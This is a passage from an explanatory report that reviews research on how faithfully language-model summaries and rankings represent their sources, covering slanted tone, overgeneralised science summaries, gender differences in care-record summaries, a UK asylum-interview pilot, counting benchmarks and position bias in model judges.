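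The models changed the tone fairly often, but they didn't consistently make products sound better, which makes the headline figure less alarming. Among the original four models, the most common change in reviews was from positive to neutral, which affected 6% to 7% of reviews for three models and 21% for the fourth. Only about 4% of reviews moved from neutral or negative to positive. In interviews, most changes were between neutral and negative, in both directions.

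To measure how often summaries over-weighted early text, the researchers cut each source into thirds and compared each third with the summary, using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. They counted a summary as biased towards the beginning if its similarity to the first third was more than 0.05 higher than its similarity to the middle third. About 6% of summaries were biased by this measure in the original four models, and 10% across all six. The highest figure was 23.7%, for Gemma 3 on reviews.

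Peer reviewers asked where the 0.05 came from, and the researchers acknowledged that it was a simple heuristic. The area chair also rejected the researchers' assumption that every part of an interview deserves equal weight, because there would then be no point in summarising it. This objection seems right, since people often put their main point first and a good summary would reflect that. Favouring early text is more worrying when a document goes through several options in turn, because the summary then favours whichever option came first.

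Asking for neutrality did not remove the slant. The researchers tried 18 remedies, including a prompt that told the model to be unbiased, cover every part of the text and preserve its sentiment. When Llama-3-8B summarised reviews with this prompt, the rate of changed tone rose slightly, from 14.5% to 15.2%, and the rate of over-weighting rose from 7.0% to 22.9%. Making negative words less likely during generation cut changes in tone to 13.6%, but over-weighting rose to 18.4%. No remedy fixed every kind of slant, and a user who tries to reduce one kind has to check that another hasn't got worse.

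### How do summaries of research lose their limits?

Quantifiers, conditions and hedges matter most in science, where they mark how far a result extends. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for three ways a summary can stretch a result. It can replace a statement about a particular number of people with a general one, change the past tense to the present, or turn a finding into advice. For example, "of the patients who took the drug, 62% slept better" might become "patients sleep better on the drug", which drops the number and makes one trial's result sound generally true. It might also become "doctors should offer the drug", a recommendation the trial's investigators may have deliberately avoided.

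The study compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, 200 abstracts from leading journals and 100 full clinical articles. For the abstracts, the odds of finding at least one of these broad conclusions were about twice as high in the summaries as in the originals. The models differed widely. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's 100 summaries of them. The three Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

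When the prompt told ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose from 65 to 80. Across the models, this instruction was associated with more overgeneralisation than a plain request for a summary. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, worked better. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at zero than at 0.7. People who use a chat window usually can't change this setting.

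Peters and Chin-Yee judged summaries by their faithfulness to the original, which is reasonable when somebody has asked only for a summary. They did not judge whether the broader claims were justified, and some surely were. Present-tense statements are normal in science writing for the public, and a well-supported result may deserve one. The study also found that newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but the newest dated from early 2025, so we can't infer from this how current models behave.

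The study did not test summaries that compare options, but such a summary could favour one option through wording alone. Suppose two sleeping pills are each tested in a trial, and the two conclusions are equally cautious. If the model writes "pill A improves sleep" and "in one trial, 62% of patients on pill B slept better", pill A sounds better established. The reader is left with a ranking, though the model has only reworded one conclusion more freely than the other.

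### Do models summarise the same facts differently for different people?

One reviewer of the study by Alessa and colleagues objected that a change of tone may reflect reasonable editorial judgment. Sam Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, avoided this objection in a 2025 study of long-term care. He took real case notes on 617 adults receiving social care in England, made a second version of each in which he changed only the person's gender, and had several models summarise both. A model should keep the same details in both summaries, whatever criteria it uses to select them.

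When given the same notes about a man and a woman, Llama 3 wrote more or less equivalent summaries, but Google's Gemma did not. Gemma's summaries emphasised men's physical and mental health needs more than women's, and used words such as "disabled" and "complex" more often for men. In one pair, Gemma described an 84-year-old man as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, but described a woman with the same notes as independent despite her limitations. Councils allocate care partly by need, so a social worker who saw only the summaries might offer the man more help, though Rickman did not measure whether this happens.

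Rickman has since been testing, in *Evaluating LLM summarisation in high-risk, public-sector contexts*, whether summaries of criminal justice texts such as sentencing remarks and offending histories keep the key facts, including those relevant to public safety. Overall, six models kept 93% of these facts in shoplifting cases and 84% in terrorism cases. The gap was less than two percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Flash and about 21 for GPT-4o mini, which kept 93% and 72% respectively. Under another method of matching facts, the overall figure for terrorism was 74%, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but every model did worse on terrorism under both methods.

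We can't tell why from these figures. The summaries might lose more because the terrorism cases contain more facts, or more unusual ones, rather than because the models have particular difficulty with the subject. The cause may not matter much to someone assessing risk, because the summaries lose more in the cases where a missing fact could do the most harm.

### Do readers decide differently?

All of these studies measured text. Alessa and colleagues added an experiment to the later version of their paper to test whether the changes matter to people. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, or model-written summaries of those reviews. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews.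 They were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

The paper's abstract describes this as "32% more likely to purchase". The difference is 32 percentage points, which makes a purchase about 62% more likely in relative terms. More importantly, the researchers used only cases in which the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. Reviews exist to influence purchases, so it would be surprising if this had no effect on people.

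The experiment shows that a badly slanted summary can change what people say they would buy, but not that ordinary summaries do. For the four models with published figures on direction, about 4% of reviews changed from neutral or negative to positive when summarised. If each of those summaries raised purchases by 32 points and the others had no effect, the average rise would be about 1.3 points. The more common change from positive to neutral would presumably reduce purchases. A small average effect is very different from the result in the headlines, but one of those 4% could still lead someone to buy a bad headset.

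*AI hotel review summaries may make booking easier* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study of the travel site Ctrip, published in *Tourism Management*. Hotel ratings fell and became more varied after Ctrip introduced AI summaries of reviews. In a separate randomised experiment, positively slanted summaries raised travellers' expectations before their trip. A plausible explanation for the lower ratings is that guests who had read a flattering summary were more disappointed by the same room. But ratings might have fallen for other reasons, and higher expectations do not show that travellers booked differently.

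The evidence is thinner for professional decisions, since the readers of company filings in the study by Lee and colleagues were models. We would most like an experiment in which trained people decide real cases, some with summaries and some without. The British government has run a fairly similar experiment.

### The asylum interview pilot

An asylum interview in the United Kingdom can produce a transcript of 50 pages or more, which a Home Office official has to study before deciding whether to grant protection. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot of a tool that summarises these transcripts. The tool uses GPT-4o, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026). The pilot ran in two eight-week phases in 2024. Sixty decision-makers used the tool in the first phase and 45 in the second, while 15 in each phase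 worked without it. Together they logged 334 cases with summaries and 95 without.

People with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. The Home Office checked a sample of decisions from both groups with its usual quality assessment. A similar proportion passed in each group, and none of the reasons for failing a decision concerned the tool. Outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly between the groups. None of the 11 users the evaluators interviewed felt the summaries had influenced their decisions.

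The pilot found a change in what officials read but no measured change in their decisions. This is mildly reassuring, but a pilot of this size could easily miss an effect. If about half the claims succeeded and the Home Office compared the outcomes of every logged case, the groups would have to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. For one nationality, or for a sample of the decisions, the difference would have to be larger. The Home Office acknowledges that the numbers were too small to test fully for different effects on different groups, which is the kind of difference Rickman found in care records.

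Before the pilot and its check on quality, technical specialists read every summary and removed the 9% they considered inaccurate or incomplete, so the officials never saw the worst ones. If the Home Office rolled out the tool without this screening and the error rate stayed the same, about one case in eleven would come with a flawed summary.

The interviews are weak evidence too, because people can't easily tell that an omission has influenced them unless they go back to the transcript. The pilot's summaries made this harder by not showing where in the transcript their information came from. Some users complained that this reduced the time they saved. Of the 26 people who answered the survey after the first phase, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information, and 23% weren't fully confident in it.

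The government's main safeguard is that decision-makers must read all the evidence and case notes for a claim, as the Home Office minister Alex Norris told Parliament in April 2026 (*Asylum*, 2026). If they do, an omission in the summary should do little damage, and the 23 minutes saved presumably come from not having to reread the transcript to refresh their memory. The Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, answers that unless someone goes back to the original interview, the tool has determined which information will inform the decision. It also complains that the Home Office has refused to disclose the prompts used to produce the summaries.

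The two sides disagree more about what busy officials will do than about the technology. A rule that officials must read everything protects applicants only if officials follow it, and the tool's appeal is that it saves reading time. The pilot's results don't include how often people went back to the transcript. It would have been useful to measure that, and whether officials who saw a summary with a known omission later noticed the missing fact.

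### Are human summaries any less slanted?

People also select, reorder and exaggerate when they summarise, so a slant in a model's summary isn't necessarily a reason to prefer a human one. When a reviewer made this point about their study, Alessa and colleagues conceded that their results don't show whether models are better or worse than people. They replied that people can't feasibly summarise at the scale models do, so what matters is whether the models' slant is acceptable. This is fair for millions of product reviews, but not for an asylum claim, which an official has to study anyway.

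Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of 100 clinical articles with summaries of the same articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise new research for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

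This is the best evidence that models slant more than people do, but it compares them with people who are unusually good at the job. Peters and Chin-Yee note that earlier studies found scientists and science reporters often overgeneralise too. The comparison also covered only versions of GPT-4 and DeepSeek, and not the Claude models, which stayed close to the originals on abstracts. A broader comparison by Liu and colleagues, using models from early 2026, still found people's summaries more factually reliable, but a factually reliable summary can still omit a detail such as the car park.

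## Does a summary of many sources report their balance correctly?

Suppose 300 people write to the library about its opening hours, and a model's summary reads: "Most respondents favour late opening, although a minority would prefer Sundays." To get this right, the model has to read each reply correctly, count the replies on each side, and decide how much weight to give each one. A letter from the staff union, for example, might reasonably count for more than a one-line email. Models are better at some of these tasks than others, and someone who sees only the summary can't tell which task caused a mistake.

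### Reading one document and combining many

Models read single documents fairly well. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, tested this with RIKER, a benchmark that generates leases, sales reports and staff evaluations from a database of invented facts, so every question has a known answer. Some questions are about one document, such as what the monthly rent is in a particular lease. Others require combining several documents, such as how many leases a landlord has or what the total rent is.

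Roig gave 33 models 110 documents at once (about 32,000 tokens). The models that accept longer inputs also received 369 documents (128,000 tokens), and some received 637 (200,000 tokens). The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of them.

| Model | One document, 32K | Combining, 32K | One document, 128K | Combining, 128K | One document, 200K | Combining, 200K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
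| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91 | 93 | 94 | 81 | 89 | 60 |
| GLM-4.5 | 94 | 95 | 95 | 69 | – | – |
| Mistral Large 3 | 90 | 86 | 89 | 61 | 81 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 71 | 70 | 27 | – | – |

At 32,000 tokens, nine of the 33 models did slightly better on questions that required combining documents than on questions about a single document, which doesn't quite support Roig's conclusion that combining is harder for every model. At 128,000 tokens all 24 models did worse on the combining questions, with a median gap of 26 percentage points, and at 200,000 tokens all 11 did. The longer sets also contained more leases, from ten in the smallest to sixty in the largest, so we can't separate the effect of length from the effect of having more leases to combine.

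At 200,000 tokens, Qwen3-Next-80B didn't finish its answers to 13% of the combining questions because it kept generating text until it hit its limit. This rarely happened on questions about one document.

When reading documents, models also sometimes report things that aren't in the text. About a tenth of Roig's questions asked about invented people absent from the documents, or about clauses that a lease didn't have. At 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3 answered 88% of the single-document questions correctly but made up answers to 30% of these trick questions. GLM-4.5 made up answers to 8% of them. A consultation summary with this fault might attribute a complaint to someone who never made it.

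None of the 33 models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and they are all at least a year behind the leading systems of late 2026.

### Is the problem reading or counting?

A model that gives a wrong total may have misread some documents, or it may have read them all correctly and miscounted. Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) designed a benchmark, *OOLONG*, that can separate these explanations. They started with ten collections of short texts that already had category labels, such as spam and ordinary text messages, or positive and negative app reviews. They discarded any text that two fairly weak models both misclassified, so the remaining texts were easy to classify.

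They then joined many texts into one long input, with a date and a user number on each, and asked questions about the whole set, such as which category was the most common, how many reviews were negative, or whether the mix changed after a certain date. They hid the labels, so the model had to classify the texts itself. An answer in words had to match exactly. A number earned partial credit of 0.75^*d*, where *d* is the size of the error, so an answer off by one scored 0.75 and an answer off by five scored 0.24.

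The benchmark's other half uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which the cast play Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours an episode. Fans had counted the dice rolls and spells in each episode by hand, and the models had to answer questions about those counts. The table gives scores out of 100 for both halves.

| Model | Short texts, 8K tokens | Short texts, 32K | Short texts, 128K | One episode, 55K | Three episodes, 175K |
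|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91 | 82 | 62 | 65 | 54 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 76 | 46 | 59 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 | 56 | 48 | 51 | 27 |
| GPT-5-nano | 71 | 48 | 39 | 43 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62 | 47 | 23 | 46 | 25 |

App reviews in this collection average about 50 tokens, so about 150 fit in 8,000 tokens and about 2,500 in 128,000. A town consultation could easily receive a number of responses in that range.

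To see whether misreading explained the decline, the researchers repeated the test with the correct category printed beside each short text, so most questions only required finding the relevant lines and counting them. The four models tested scored only 0.8 to 10.9 points higher, and the gains weren't consistently larger on longer inputs. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in finding and counting, at least when the texts are this easy to categorise. Consultation replies are harder to categorise (for example, "B, but not if the staff have to do it without extra pay"), so a model that summarises them will probably make more reading errors than the benchmark suggests.

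The low scores partly reflect unanswered questions. With 256,000 tokens of short texts, Gemini 3 Pro failed to answer 45% of the questions because it used up its allowance while reasoning. GPT-5.2 often declined the task as impossible. At that length it attempted 32% of the questions and got 53% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% right. Declining is better than inventing a count, so GPT-5.2's position at the bottom of the table is a little unfair. But a model asked for a summary doesn't need to decline. It can write "many respondents" instead of giving a count, and a benchmark that scores numbers would not detect this.

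Bertsch and colleagues ran GPT-5-nano at high and low reasoning settings and found that the high setting did better on short inputs but made almost no difference beyond 64,000 tokens. They suspect that a model with enough room labels every text in turn, and stops doing so when the input is too long.

### What do newer results add?

The leading systems of late 2026 are stronger than the models in the table, but the task is not solved. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (October 2026) reports that frontier models "have not yet saturated" the short-text half. It also reports that a fairly small model with special training matched GPT-5.4 on documents longer than 40,000 tokens, so performance doesn't depend on size alone.

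Results also vary between attempts. In *TrajLong* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 78% on the short texts over three attempts, but scored 91% when the researchers took the best of the three. The gap suggests that the model often answered a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on another, so someone who asks for a summary only once, as people usually do, may get the wrong answer. These figures may come from a different mix of text lengths, so they aren't comparable with the table.

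How a system works through the text seems to matter at least as much as which model it uses. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports results on 199 of the short-text questions. A frontier model that read each document in one go scored 59%. The best earlier system, a coding agent using GPT-5, scored 72%. A system whose agents could start further agents scored 90% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, though some of that last improvement may come from the change of model.

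Adding a search tool is not enough. Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a tool that retrieved relevant lines from the *Critical Role* transcripts, and it scored 16 points lower on single episodes than when it read everything. Search works well when the answer is in one place, but a count needs every instance, and search results don't show whether any were missed.

### Why do small errors ruin a long count?

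Shan and colleagues, who found in September 2026 that models count better when they list the records first, also tested in the same study how much the total depends on that list. They let Qwen3-8B list the records in a long passage, then erased its internal representation of either the original records or the list before it gave the total. It was right 97% of the time without the records, the same as with nothing erased, but only 1% of the time without the list. The model had taken the total from its list, so it was unlikely to recover a record it had left out.

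Omissions become more common as the passage gets longer, even when the number of records to count stays the same. With five records, the reasoning version of Ministral 3 8B gave the right total 97% of the time in 1,000 tokens of text and 70% of the time in 20,000 tokens. Gemma 4 E4B's accuracy fell from 100% to 43%.

The chance of missing at least one item also rises with the number of items. The table uses the earlier formula, (1 − *g*)^*N*, to calculate the chance of missing none of *N* items, where *g* is the chance of missing each one.

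| Failure rate per item | 20 items | 100 items | 300 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 74% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | Almost zero |

By the same reasoning, Ministral's 70% chance of counting five records correctly implies a failure rate of about 7% per record. If that rate stayed the same for twenty records, the chance of a correct total would be 0.7⁴, or 24%. To have a 90% chance of counting the library's 300 replies exactly, the model could miss no more than about one reply in 2,800.

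The formula is only an approximation. Shan and colleagues estimated the failure rate from the final totals instead of observing each omission, and the formula assumes that one omission doesn't make another more likely. It also doesn't account for a model missing one record, counting another twice, and arriving at the right number by luck.

Most summaries also don't need an exact total. Suppose 165 of the 300 people favour late opening and 135 favour Sundays. If the model overlooks 5% of the replies at random, it will count about 157 against 128, which is still a 55% majority. To produce a tie, it would have to miss 30 replies from the larger side and none from the smaller one. A summary can therefore miss many replies and still be right to say "most", unless the result is close or the omissions fall mainly on one side. That might happen if, for instance, parents who want Sundays write longer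 and less direct replies than commuters who want late opening.

### How well do models weigh conflicting sources?

Counting is not enough when some sources deserve more weight than others. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to try to measure whether summaries get the overall balance right. It states the correct balance as a formula and compares each summary with it.

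Each source *j* gets a score *z*ⱼ, such as how positive a film review is. A rule *G* turns the scores of all *n* sources into one target, *z* = *G*(*z*₁, …, *z*ₙ), and the score of the summary itself should match that target. DeYoung and colleagues assumed that *G* is a weighted mean:

*z* = (1/*n*) × (*α*₁*z*₁ + *α*₂*z*₂ + … + *α*ₙ*z*ₙ)

Here *αⱼ* is the weight of source *j*. In a medical review, a large, precise trial would have more weight than a small one. *G* is an aggregation rule in the sense used earlier, and any summary with an "on balance" conclusion depends on some version of it, even if no one chose one.

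For films, the target was the share of critics who gave a positive review, as published by the website Rotten Tomatoes. This simple measure has a well-known oddity, which is that it ignores how much each critic liked the film. A film that ten critics mildly like gets 100%, while one that nine critics adore and one dislikes gets 90%. A summary that called the second film better received would be wrong by this measure, though many readers would agree with it.

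The data covered 9,095 films and 244,000 reviews. A member of the website's staff had written a short consensus for each film. The researchers used a separate model to score how positive each summary was, then calculated the correlation across films between these scores and the share of positive reviews. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together.

The researchers also tested whether the summaries responded to changes in the evidence. For films with mixed reviews, they deleted between 10% and 100% of the positive reviews, and did the same with the negative ones. A summary should become less favourable as positive reviews are removed.

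| Writer | Correlation with all the reviews | Correlation after deleting some reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.900 | 0.677 |
| QT, which selects sentences from the reviews | 0.788 | 0.796 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.783 | 0.742 |
| PRIMERA, which was designed to summarise several documents | 0.780 | 0.756 |
| Rotten Tomatoes staff | 0.836 | Not tested |

When given all the reviews, GPT-4 followed the critics more closely than the website's own staff did. But its summaries averaged 133 tokens, compared with 31 for the staff's, so it had more room to convey how good a film was. The correlation is also a lenient test, because a writer who made every film sound slightly better than its reviews did would get the same score as one who conveyed the reviews accurately.

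GPT-4 then did much worse when the mix of reviews changed. The models in general reacted too weakly to such changes, and tended to jump between favourable and unfavourable summaries instead of moving gradually with the evidence. DeYoung and colleagues could only speculate about the reason. One possibility is that the models had seen the films' published verdicts in training, which seems plausible for GPT-4 because the prompt named the film. If the training data described a film as a flop, the model's summary may stay unfavourable even after someone deletes the bad reviews. Bertsch and colleagues checked for a similar problem by asking newer models about *Critical Role* episodes without showing them the transcripts, and the best run got only 6 of 100 questions right. A consultation in a small town is also unlikely to be in any training data, but summaries about well-known drugs or politicians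 might draw on what the model learned in training.

The researchers also shuffled the reviews. This shouldn't affect a consensus, but the summaries' verdicts changed with the order.

### Did anyone ask for a verdict?

GPT-4's figure of 0.900 depends on details of the prompt. When DeYoung and colleagues first asked GPT-4 to summarise the reviews, it described them one by one. Telling it to use the same language as the reviews made little difference. Showing it an example helped somewhat, as did asking for an "opinionated summary". The final prompt also told it to use its own words.

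Here, a plain request for a summary produced something close to extraction, and the researchers had to ask for the verdict. They looked at only five films while adjusting the prompt, and the model dates from June 2023, so this doesn't show what a current model does by default. It does show that a model can leave the verdict out, and that the 0.900 measures how well GPT-4 gave a verdict on request, not how well it does when it adds one unprompted.

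Some later models, such as GPT-5, seem to handle conflicting reviews better, but Aghaebe and colleagues found that others still do badly when they aggregate the reviews while writing the summary.

### Clinical evidence is harder to score

DeYoung and colleagues ran the same kind of test on about 2,600 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of clinical trials. Each review contains a statistical analysis of its trials and a written conclusion. They checked whether a summary of the trials agreed with the analysis about whether the treatment had a statistically significant effect.

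The researchers measured this with RobotReviewer, a program that predicts whether a text reports a significant effect. GPT-4's summaries agreed with the analysis 64.0% of the time and the human-written conclusions 68.6% of the time. However, only about a third of the reviews found a significant effect, so always answering "no effect" would also be right about two-thirds of the time. The researchers therefore also reported F1, which gives equal weight to detecting effects and detecting their absence. Always answering "no effect" would score about 0.41. GPT-4 scored 0.628, slightly above the human-written conclusions at 0.577.

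This does not show that GPT-4 weighed trials better than Cochrane's experts, because the measure can penalise appropriate caution. In a review of ibuprofen for children with migraine, the statistical analysis found a significant benefit, and the experts wrote that low-quality evidence from two small trials showed that ibuprofen "appears to improve pain freedom". RobotReviewer classified this as reporting no effect, which counted against the experts. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have done well because it opened with strong, direct statements about whether a treatment worked, which are easier for a program to classify.

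The researchers also took 139 reviews with conflicting trials and removed trials until the overall result should have changed from an effect to no effect, or the reverse. GPT-4's summaries agreed with the new result 53.0% of the time, so they often didn't reflect the change. This is a more serious problem than a low score on the original reviews, because people who update a medical review need to know when new trials alter its conclusion.

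Requiring a summary to agree with a significance test is debatable. Two results that fall just on either side of the usual threshold may rest on almost identical evidence, and good summaries of them would sound similar. This is Rudner's problem again, since somebody had to decide how much evidence is enough. DeYoung and colleagues propose letting a system choose among several drafts or return none, a method that belongs with the tests described later.

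### Do summaries lose minority views?

A summary can report the majority view correctly and still represent everyone else badly. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces DeliberationBank, a dataset for measuring this. The researchers asked 3,000 people in the United States about technology, social media and public policy, using ten questions with 300 people for each, and had models summarise the written answers. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions, then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it would be for making policy.

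The researchers trained a small model to predict people's ratings so that they could compare 18 models on many more summaries than people could rate. Its predictions had an average correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, compared with about 0.20 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model they tested as a judge. A correlation of 0.48 is only moderate, although some disagreement is unavoidable because each rating came from a single person.

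The trained judge was better at ranking whole models than at predicting individual ratings, but this advantage was smaller for representation, which matters most here. When it ranked five models by how well they represented people's opinions, its ranking had a correlation of 0.60 with the ranking from human ratings. A random ranking of five models would correlate at least that well about one time in six.

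To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two topics: tariffs and how AI has changed people's lives. They defined a minority in two ways. The first definition covered people who said their opinion differed from that of most Americans. For the second, the researchers used software to select roughly the tenth of answers with the most unusual content. It compared each answer about tariffs with others that took the same side, and each answer about AI with others about AI.

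| Definition of a minority | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who thought their opinion was unusual | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Answers with unusual content | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The gap is the difference between how well the summaries represented the majority and the minority, on the judge's scale from 0 to 1. Gaps on this scale are larger than they look, because one point on the original rating scale equals only 0.125. A gap of 0.08 is therefore about two-thirds of a point out of five, and 0.03 is about a quarter of a point. The best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07 in overall score. When the researchers formed the groups at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size alone doesn't explain the larger gaps.

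It is less clear that the summaries are at fault. Neither definition picks out people on the less popular side, whom a consultation would normally call the minority. One person who felt unusual had written that they weren't sure about tariffs and that more data was needed, which is a fairly common view. One of the unusual answers about AI came from someone who used it for help with fermenting kombucha. Leaving that detail out of a summary of 1,000 opinions would not make the summary worse. The two definitions also selected almost entirely different people.

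The judge could also be responsible for part of the gap. It was trained on ordinary ratings and may be worse at recognising unusual opinions that a summary does include. We would need ratings from people in these groups to find out.

Still, the direction of the result was similar across most models and under both definitions, and the average could include some serious omissions. A gap of a quarter of a point could mean that every minority opinion lost a little, or that most lost nothing and a few disappeared completely. The second case would be worse for the library. If a handful of the 300 replies come from wheelchair users who can't reach the building after the last accessible bus, a summary should mention them even though they make up only 2% of the replies.

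The number of opinions also affected average scores, which improved as the researchers increased the input from 10 opinions to about 100. Increasing it to 300 didn't improve them further.

### When do models do as well as people?

The case for trusting the models is strongest when the input is short and the reader needs only a rough verdict. GPT-4 matched professional film summarisers by DeYoung and colleagues' measure in 2023, and much better models now exist. Gemini 3 Pro scored 91 on 150 short reviews, and someone who skimmed them once and wrote "most people liked it" from memory would probably score lower. People get tired, lose their place, and remember the angriest review. A model can also repeat the task for almost nothing, so a user who doubts a figure can ask again and see whether it changes.

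The comparisons by Liu and colleagues and by Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that people may still have an advantage over models where the balance depends on judgment about the evidence. The people in those studies worked carefully on a limited amount of text. Their situation was roughly that of a civil servant with 30 replies to read, rather than 3,000.

For very long inputs, there is almost no evidence on whether models do better or worse than people, because OOLONG, RIKER and DeliberationBank do not compare the two on the same task. Fans of *Critical Role* have counted events across hundreds of hours of conversation, but they were unpaid, worked episode by episode and did several rounds of checking. A council that wants an equally reliable count of 3,000 replies would have to pay people to work that way, or have a model label the replies one at a time and an ordinary program add up the labels.

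## Do a model's rankings and choices survive a change of presentation?

We can check a model's count against the right answer, but people may never agree on which of five designs for a new library is the best. We can still check whether the model gives the same answer twice. If it names a different winner after someone shuffles the designs, its choice depended on their order, which nobody intended.

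There are three common ways to get a ranking out of a model.

| Method | What the model does | Requests for five designs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Marks each design on its own | 5 | The marks drift with the layout of the marking scheme |
| Comparing pairs | Picks the better of two designs, for every pair | 10, or 20 with each pair in both orders | The preferences go round in a circle |
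| Ordering a list | Reads all the designs and puts them in order | 1 | The result depends on the input order |

Researchers often measure how much a ranking has changed with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Suppose a model ranks five designs P, Q, R, S, T, and after a shuffle ranks them Q, R, P, S, T. Of the ten pairs, two have changed order (P with Q, and P with R) and eight have not, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. For *n* items, tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs, *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. The share of pairs that changed order is (1 − tau)/2, which is 20% here.

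Tau treats all pairs alike. Swapping only P and Q, the top two, gives a tau of 0.8, and so does swapping only S and T, the bottom two, but only the first swap changes which building the library builds. A reader who wants to know whether the winner is stable also needs to know how often the top item changes.

### Marks that depend on the marking scheme

A model that scores items one at a time can still show position bias, the effect on its output of where an item stands in the input, because the marking scheme is itself a list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, asked six open-weight models to mark a text from 1 to 5, using a description of each mark. They repeated this with the descriptions in ten different orders, so that each mark appeared in each place twice. A model unaffected by the order would choose each place 20% of the time. On summaries of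 news articles, Gemma-3-27B chose the mark listed last 31.4% of the time and the one listed first 11.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite tendency.

When a prompt asks for marks on several criteria, the order of the criteria also shifts the marks. This happened in 58 of 60 combinations of model and criterion. In the worst case, a criterion's average mark moved by 0.80 points on the five-point scale.

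Xu and colleagues tested whether this changes winners by ranking four candidate texts for each prompt twice, once with marks averaged over the ten orders and once with marks from the usual order. The average tau between the two rankings ranged from 0.65 to 0.85 across models and datasets, and the top candidate changed for 15% to 41% of prompts.

GPT-OSS-120B was the least biased of the six models, with almost no overall lean towards any position, yet its top candidate changed for 21% to 38% of prompts. This can happen because the overall lean is an average over many texts. If a model favours the first position on one text and the last position on another, the two biases cancel out in the average but still distort the scores for both texts.

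If the two rankings were unrelated, the top candidate of four would change 75% of the time, so these judges' rankings are far from random. Some of the changes may also be harmless, because the models give nearly the same whole number every time in the usual order. Candidates must therefore often tie for first place, and averaging over ten orders would break those ties. In those cases, though, a library that announced a winner would only be reporting how the tie was broken.

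Telling the models to ignore the order of the options barely changed the bias. Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, cut it by about a third.

### Circular preferences

A model that compares two designs at a time doesn't have to apply a scoring scale consistently. *Who can we trust?* (2026) reports earlier findings that such comparisons tend to be more stable than scores and closer to human judgment. The verdict can still change when the two designs are presented in reverse order, so careful users ask in both orders.

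Asking about each pair in both orders doesn't help if the model prefers design P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. No ranking of the three designs agrees with all three verdicts, so somebody has to overrule one. In Condorcet's paradox, a group of voters produces a cycle like this even though each voter is consistent, whereas here the cycle comes from a single model.

The library could easily miss this if it saved time by comparing every design with one reference design. With P as the reference, R beats it and Q loses to it, so the order is R, P, Q. With Q as the reference, the order is P, Q, R, and with R, it is Q, R, P. Each design comes first once, but a library that tries only one reference sees a ranking that looks sensible. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) reports that circular preferences similarly made the rankings on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that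 compares language models, sensitive to the choice of reference.

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) defines the violation rate as the share of possible triples that form cycles. Five designs give ten triples, of which at most five can be cycles at once. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would average 25%. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found lower rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

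It is debatable how much of this is a fault. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), which is about using models to decide which cases to deal with first, and *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) both cite earlier findings that cycles are more common among items of similar quality. The latter also cites a finding that ties account for 85% to 90% of violations. For instance, a model might rate P and Q equal, and Q and R equal, but prefer P to R. People do the same when each difference is too small to notice but the combined difference is not. *Pair Difficulty Matters* argues that a well-calibrated judge will often behave like this on close pairs, so we shouldn't treat all inconsistency as a defect.

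A model's comparisons are least dependable when the options are nearly equal. It seems right not to fault the model for that, but a library that has to pick one design needs the most help when the designs are close. If the model isn't allowed to declare a tie, its user won't know that they were close.

### Rankings that depend on the input order

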